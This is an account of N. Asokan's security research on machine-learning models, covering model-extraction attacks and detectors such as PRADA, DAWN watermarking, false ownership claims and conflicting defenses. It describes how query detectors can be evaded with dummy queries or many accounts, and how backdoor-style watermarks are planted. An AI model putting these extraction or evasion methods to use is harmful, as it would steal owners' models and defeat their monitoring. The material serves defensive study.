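*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) first presents stronger attacks for copying a model. The attacker starts with a few real images, trains a rough copy on the model's answers, uses the copy to create artificial images that should be informative, and sends those as further queries. Against a model that recognizes handwritten digits, about 100,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 97.9 percent of test images, compared with 95.1 percent for an earlier attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. On a traffic-sign model, the new attacks improved on earlier ones by as much as 46 percentage points.

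Their defense, PRADA, detects queries created this way by measuring the distances between them. It compares each new query with the nearest stored query that received the same answer. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker who makes new images by changing old ones in fixed steps produces many nearly equal distances. Once a customer has sent about 100 queries, PRADA applies a standard statistical test of how closely the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

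The team simulated 30 ordinary customers with 6,000 queries each, and ran four attacks. On the digit model, PRADA raised no false alarms. It detected the attacks that start from real images after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched to artificial images. A slower attack by Florian Tramèr and colleagues made 5,560 queries before PRADA detected it.

Attacks on the traffic-sign model were harder to detect. With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, PRADA caught both earlier attacks but missed one of the team's own, whose large steps produced natural-looking distances between queries. A more sensitive setting caught that attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of pictures of the same sign as it approached, which is a normal way to use such a model.

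An attacker who knows about PRADA can also add dummy queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself uses. Spreading the queries over enough accounts would work too, because PRADA examines each customer separately.

### Was extraction a real threat?

PRADA's tests used small models and attackers with few real images. In 2019 Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues published Knockoff Nets, an attack on much larger image classifiers. It sends the model ordinary photographs that can be unrelated to the model's task. PRADA was not designed to detect this, and *D-ADD* (2025), which presents a newer defense, describes PRADA as unsuitable against such attacks.

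In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues tested how much the Knockoff Nets attack depended on its assumptions. These were that the attacker has a ready-made image model to start from and unlimited photographs, and that the target returns a probability for every possible answer rather than only its top choice. Under these conditions, the team sent 100,000 photographs to each of five models and trained copies that were between 53.5 and 94.8 percent accurate. They separately compared copies trained on full probabilities with copies trained on top answers alone.

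| What the model recognizes | Original | Copy, main test | Copy, second test: probabilities | Copy, second test: top answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (256 classes) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species (200 classes) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Diabetic eye disease (5 classes) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
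| Animals and vehicles (10 classes) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

Hiding the probabilities made the copies of the bird and object models much less accurate but had almost no effect on the copy of the traffic-sign model. The attack also worked much less well when the owner had trained a model from scratch instead of adapting a ready-made one. One traffic-sign model trained from scratch was 91.5 percent accurate, but its copy reached only 54.5 percent.

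The team also built a filter that learns to tell images relevant to the model's task from unrelated photographs. It checks each query separately, so using several accounts does not help the attacker. For the traffic-sign and eye-disease models, it caught 99 percent of attack queries and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of legitimate ones. For the object model, whose legitimate images closely resemble the attacker's photographs, it caught 63 percent of attack queries and wrongly flagged 44 percent of legitimate ones.

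The same weakness led Atli and colleagues to conclude that the threat was real. Someone who knows what a model does can often collect suitable images from search engines or data vendors. Their queries would then look just like a customer's, so no filter of this kind could detect them. The team argued this point without testing it, but it follows from how the filter works. They recommended more research on deterrence, meaning ways to recognize a stolen model.

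### DAWN: marking the copy

The group had proposed one such method a few months earlier, in *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019). Owners could already watermark a model by training it to give particular wrong answers to a secret set of inputs, but that doesn't help against extraction, because the attacker trains the copy. *DAWN* describes a way to make attackers plant the watermark themselves when they train the copy.

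DAWN sits between the model and its customers and gives wrong answers to a tiny share of queries. It chooses these queries by combining each one with a secret key to compute a number that looks random to anyone without the key. If the number is below a cutoff, DAWN shuffles the most likely answers. The same query always gets the same answer, so asking again or from another account doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. An attacker who trains a copy of the model on the answers also trains it on the wrong ones, which large neural networks readily memorize.

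The owner keeps a record of the wrong answers each customer received and publishes a timestamped hash of it. If a suspicious model appears, a trusted judge sends it the recorded queries. The model counts as a copy if it repeats more than half of the mistakes, and the record shows whose queries produced the copy.

Only a small share of a model's answers has to be wrong for its owner to identify a copy. For a traffic-sign model, 47 wrong answers in 100,000 were enough, and none of the six models tested needed more than 0.5 percent. In the extraction tests, the copies repeated between 71 and 100 percent of the wrong answers, so all six were identifiable. Szyller and colleagues calculated that, even with a million customers' records to check, the chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated model would be below 1 in 2^64. The calculation assumes that an unrelated model would match the wrong answers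 only by chance, and Asokan's group later showed that dishonest accusers can break this assumption in ownership schemes.

DAWN can identify a stolen copy only if the thief lets others query it. An attacker with plenty of suitable data can also remove the watermark by training the copy further, or by extracting a second copy from the first. Honest customers also receive wrong answers, which Atli and colleagues noted may be unacceptable in a service such as malware detection.

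### Distillation and the view from 2025

In a May 2025 talk, *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan said that current ways of preventing or detecting model extraction "are not effective". He still favored deterrence but had doubts about watermarks, which tend to be fragile and make a model less useful. He considered fingerprinting more promising. It identifies a copy by characteristics the original already has, so the owner doesn't have to add any.

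The issue had reached commercial chatbots by January 2025, when OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of inappropriately copying ChatGPT through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Asokan cites this dispute in his slides as an example of model extraction. He also links to a distillation service that OpenAI offers its customers, and suggests that deriving models from other models may become a desirable business. He defines stealing as deriving a model without the owner's consent, so distillation that the owner permits is not stealing.

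His group's results from 2018 and 2019 concern image classifiers, and Asokan notes that methods for extracting those do not always work on language models. The results therefore don't show how easily someone could copy a chatbot. But the difficulty that Atli and colleagues identified also applies to chatbots, because an attacker's questions can look like anyone else's.

### Honors for the earlier work

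The main honors Asokan received in these years were for systems and mobile security, and none of the citations mentions machine learning. He became a Fellow of the engineering association IEEE in January 2017 for contributions to system security and privacy, according to Aalto University's *Professor N. Asokan named an IEEE Fellow*. The computing association ACM made him a Fellow in its 2018 class for contributions to systems security and privacy, especially of mobile systems. It honored that class at a banquet in June 2019.

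ACM's special interest group on security, SIGSAC, also gave him its Outstanding Innovation Award in 2018. The citation, which HAIC published, says his research on fair exchange, device pairing and mobile TEEs "led to large-scale deployment". That is true of device pairing and TEEs, but hardly anyone deployed his fair exchange protocols.

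## What has he found and argued about AI security since returning to Waterloo?

Asokan returned to the University of Waterloo in September 2019. In an interview with the university that April, he said he knew it as a former student and employee, and called its students a "very compelling attraction". He hoped to work with its machine learning experts and strengthen systems security in CrySP, its security and privacy group.

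From May 2021 to November 2025 he was also executive director of Waterloo's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute. The University of Waterloo credits him with bringing in several large industry partners, including Mastercard Canada, which gave half a million dollars for research. It also says he played a key role in setting up the National Cybersecurity Consortium, which administers nearly $80 million in research and training funds across Canada.

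Much of his AI research since returning to Waterloo has tested defenses under conditions their designers left out, such as when a model owner lies.

### Framing an innocent owner

Watermarks and fingerprints are tools for model ownership resolution, a procedure for deciding whether a suspect model was derived from someone else's. As with DAWN, the group's method of marking stolen copies, a judge sends the accuser's test inputs to the suspect model and counts it as stolen if it gives enough of the expected answers. Researchers had mostly studied whether a thief could escape detection. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an accuser could frame someone. Asokan and his co-authors presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2024.

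An honest owner plants an ordinary watermark by training the model to give wrong labels to some unusual images, then registers a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the model and the images. An independent model should match few of those labels. A dishonest accuser skips that training and alters the images slightly until the model misclassifies them. Many of these adversarial examples also fool other models built for the same task. The accuser makes this more likely by training several more models and adjusting the images until they fool those too.

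The timestamp should stop an accuser from tailoring a watermark to a model that someone else has already released. But this accuser can know nothing about the suspect model and needs only similar training data. The accuser can register the images, wait for a competitor to release a model, and produce evidence with an earlier date.

Liu and colleagues tried this against six ownership schemes, including DAWN. Whether a false claim succeeds depends on how many matches the judge requires. The team considered a threshold halfway between the scores of independent models and those of known copies the most sensible, and every false claim passed it. For a standard watermark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, that threshold was 29 percent, and a model falsely claimed as a copy matched 94 percent.

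With the strictest threshold, 35 of 42 false claims still succeeded. Six of the seven failures involved one scheme for which the judge required a perfect match, and the seventh involved DAWN.

The team also made a false claim against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that analyzes faces, without knowing its design or training data. Amazon's model matched 68 percent of the false watermark, above even the standard scheme's strict threshold of 59 percent. Making the images took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, excluding the time to train the extra models. An accuser could also claim a model more accurate than their own. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75 percent accuracy was enough to claim one with 86 percent.

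### What it costs to stop false claims

The judge, rather than the accuser, could choose the watermark images. But then every owner would have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few would ever have a dispute. Asokan had designed his fair exchange protocols to avoid this kind of bottleneck. Owners extract fingerprints from a finished model, so the judge doesn't have to be involved until a dispute arises.

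Alternatively, the judge could train several independent models and run the accuser's images on them. If those models look stolen too, the claim is false. The judge has to pay for the training, and an accuser who can file many claims may learn enough about the judge's models to craft images that don't trigger on them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules would not cover the choice of watermark images. For fingerprints, the proof would have to cover the model's entire training, which they think would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

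Innocent owners could also protect themselves with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that they no longer fool it. In a test on CIFAR-10, this cut the match from 94.3 to 32.5 percent but also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long. Even 32.5 percent is above the middle threshold for the standard watermark, so this owner could still have lost the case.

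The attack may not work against models trained on rare or private data, a question Liu and colleagues left for later research. But they knew of no existing model with a timestamp. Without one, an accuser can query a released model and tailor the images to it, which makes a false claim easier to make.

Asokan has called fingerprinting more promising than watermarking, but two of the six schemes that failed used fingerprints. *FIT-Print* (2025) presents attacks on three existing methods and a fingerprint meant to resist false claims.

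### Defenses that undo each other

A company may want to prove that it owns a model, keep attackers from fooling it, and protect the people whose data was used to train it. Researchers usually test a defense only against the risk it is meant to reduce. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) combined three ways of proving ownership with two other defenses, adversarial training and differentially private training. Differentially private training limits the influence of each training record and adds noise, so that the model reveals little about any one person.

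They trained more than 1,000 models on three standard image collections: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. A pair of defenses counted as conflicting if either defense weakened too much or the model's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. They published the work in 2022 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2023.

| Proof of ownership | With differential privacy | With adversarial training |
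|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the model | Conflict: recognition of the watermark fell from 97–99% to 12–36% | Conflict: accuracy on adversarial examples fell by 17–18 points on two of the three collections |
| Watermark in the training data | No conflict, but a weaker signal | Conflict: the signal almost disappeared |
| Fingerprint | No conflict | No conflict |

The model watermark conflicts with private training because the model has to memorize the unusual watermark images, while private training limits what it can learn from any single image. The watermark's conflict with adversarial training surprised Szyller and Asokan. The watermark survived, but the model became easier to fool. The fingerprint had no conflicts, but it sometimes identified an independent model as stolen because the model's owner had used similar data.

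Weakening one defense did not restore the other. But training the watermark separately, without the privacy protection, restored it on the digit and clothing datasets. On CIFAR-10, watermark recognition rose only to 67 percent, which still counted as a conflict. Szyller and Asokan left open whether a model trained this way is still private. The CIFAR-10 result also matters little in practice, because private training alone had reduced that model's accuracy to 38 percent.

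An owner who knows about a conflict between two defenses can choose the more important one. But one company may sell the data, another train the model and a third run it. If the seller has watermarked the data, the buyer can erase the watermark through adversarial training without either company noticing. Szyller and Asokan argued that researchers should test for such conflicts rather than leave them to engineers.

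### Explaining and predicting conflicts

A defense can also make an unrelated risk worse. Adversarial training, for example, makes it easier to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That matters if the records come from patients or dating app users. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed such effects in *SoK* and conjectured that overfitting and memorization explain them. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorizes a record when it gets that record right largely because the record was in its training data. Many attacks exploit one or the other, and defenses can increase, reduce or depend on them.

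The survey lists factors that affect both, such as the amount of training data and the size of the model. To predict an effect, a researcher checks how the defense changes a factor and how that change affects the risk. If different factors lead to different predictions, the researcher has to judge which factor matters most, which can depend on the attack. Duddu and colleagues predicted two effects that nobody had studied and confirmed both in experiments. That supports the conjecture, but two cases are a small test of an explanation meant to cover so many defenses. The survey won a Distinguished Paper Award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

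Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) returned to pairs of defenses in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. They proposed DEF\CON, a set of questions for predicting, without running an experiment, whether two defenses will work together. The first question is whether both apply at the same stage (before, during or after training).

- **Same stage:** they conflict if the second defense changes the whole model or dataset, because it then overrides the first. Otherwise they are compatible.
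- **Different stages:** they conflict if the earlier defense makes use of a weakness that the later one removes. Otherwise they are compatible.

DEF\CON predicts a conflict between differentially private training and a watermark that the owner adds to the data before training, and the earlier experiments had found one. The watermark uses a backdoor, a hidden response that attackers can also plant in a model by tampering with its training data, and private training makes backdoors less effective. A simpler rule wrongly treats the two defenses as compatible because they apply at different stages.

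DEF\CON also correctly predicts a conflict between the same watermark and adversarial training, but for a reason that doesn't match the 2022 experiments. The prediction is based on the assumption that adversarial training destroys the watermark, whereas Szyller and Asokan found that the watermark survived and made the model easier to fool.

DEF\CON was right about seven of eight pairs from earlier papers. Duddu and colleagues report this as 90 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs. The simpler rule scored 40 percent. But the researchers had used earlier research to refine DEF\CON, so this was not an independent test.

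They then tested 30 new pairs on pictures of clothing and faces, and DEF\CON was right about 27. Its balanced accuracy was 81 percent, the figure in Asokan's slides. Adjusting the settings made one of the three wrongly predicted pairs compatible, as DEF\CON had predicted, which raised the score to the 86 percent given in the paper's abstract.

Before that adjustment, DEF\CON had correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight conflicts. Missing a conflict is more dangerous than flagging a compatible pair, because a company could deploy a defense that no longer works. Duddu and colleagues present DEF\CON as a low-effort way to avoid testing, but these results suggest using it to choose which pairs to test.

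The group also built a Python library for such tests, described in *Amulet* (2025). The library organizes attacks, defenses and measurements by risk, so that a user can apply a defense against one risk and measure its effect on another.

### Hardware evidence about models

Asokan has also applied his work on trusted execution environments (TEEs) to machine learning. A developer may claim that a model has a certain accuracy or was trained on certain data, but customers and regulators often cannot check. *Laminator* (2024) describes how attestation can support such claims. The developer trains or tests the model inside a TEE, which signs evidence of what it ran. A customer or regulator checks the signatures using certificates from the TEE's manufacturer and combines the evidence into a "property card" for the model. The prototype used Intel's SGX.

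*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to large generative models and large datasets. It combines Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor that has its own security features. It tracks a large dataset with a hash that it can update piece by piece. It added less than 11 percent overhead for common operations, and the team verified the protocol under its stated adversary model with an automated checker.

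This kind of evidence can show which program ran on which data, but not that an accuracy or fairness test was a good one. Whoever checks the evidence also has to trust the chip maker.

*Locket*, another of the group's projects, is designed to let a chatbot company charge extra for some features. Asokan explains in *A Brief Introduction to Secure Systems Group @KTH* that the company trains a small add-on for each paid feature, which makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer sends a query, the service applies the add-ons for the features that customer has not bought. In one test reported in *Locket* (2025), locking mathematics reduced a model's mathematics score from 0.40 to zero without lowering its scores on database queries and summaries. The design is meant for customers who can only query the model, because someone with a copy of it could leave out the add-ons.

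### His public statements on AI

False ownership claims are one of Asokan's examples of a wider problem. In his talk *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* (slides from May 2025), he calls for "widely accepted, streamlined adversary models". He wants researchers to state what data an attacker has, how much of the model they can see, how many queries they can make, and whether they follow the rules.

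He also complains about "sloppy terminology". He dislikes the phrase "adversarial attacks" because "there are no benign attacks". He answers those who treat "adaptive adversaries" as a special category by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Every defense should therefore hold up against attackers who know how it works. In his 2026 slides for KTH, he again uses the example of false claims to ask whether AI security proposals model attackers correctly.

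He has given another talk, "Can we trust AI-based systems?", to broader audiences in several countries. In the slides, titled *Confidence in AI*, he goes through the stages of building and using a model and asks at each one, "Where is the adversary? What is its target?" People who supply data can corrupt the model, and software libraries can leak the training data. Customers can steal the model, and the company running it can misuse their queries. For instance, a service that checks apps for malware could record which apps each customer has.

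The slides also cover harm without an attacker, such as bias in predictive policing. They list "unaligned AI" and "AI-enabled fraud" as further concerns, but devote only one slide to both. In his conclusion, Asokan calls fraud a growing concern and names alignment, fairness and explainability as related issues. The research topics he lists for his own group are in security and privacy.

In a 2025 address to his old high school in Sri Lanka, Asokan described four technological revolutions he had lived through: computers and software, the internet, mobile phones and AI. He expected AI to affect humanity far more than the other three combined, though he said nobody knows how far it will go. He told the students that they could not count on starting in a junior job and working their way up, as their parents had. He said those who learned to use AI in their own profession would be more likely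 to succeed, and that AI would let more people run a company alone.

Asokan then turned to security, privacy and ethics, the last of which he called an even bigger concern than the other two. His slides, *Promises and pitfalls of technological revolutions*, again list unaligned AI and AI-enabled fraud. In the address, he said computer scientists now face the questions of whether AI could turn against humanity and how to align its goals with ours. He also raised fake news and the unfair use of artists' work to train models. He did not offer answers or estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

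His comments on regulation were about the collection and use of personal data, and his example was Europe's data protection law. He said such questions need both technologists and people who understand law and policy. He noted that his training had included no philosophy or ethics, and advised future scientists and engineers to study some.

### Recent honors and the post at KTH

Asokan became a Fellow of the Royal Society of Canada in 2023. When Waterloo named him a University Professor in April 2026, he called the honor a tribute to his students and collaborators. He was one of three people to receive the title that year, and the sixth from the computer science school since 2006.

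In its announcement, the university lists his work on AI among his main contributions. It also says that Intel built his group's techniques against model extraction into "OpenVino", which it describes as open-source software for federated learning, a way of training a model on data that stays with its separate owners. But Intel's OpenVINO is a toolkit for running trained models, so the university may have confused two products.

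At KTH, Asokan is building a second Secure Systems Group with support from WASP, a Swedish research program on AI and autonomous systems. He plans to start with two postdoctoral researchers and recruit two doctoral students to work with them. KTH and WASP have committed to opening an assistant professorship in about two years. He will consider the effort a success if both postdocs are strong candidates for assistant professorships at top institutions and the new assistant professor is able to take over the group.
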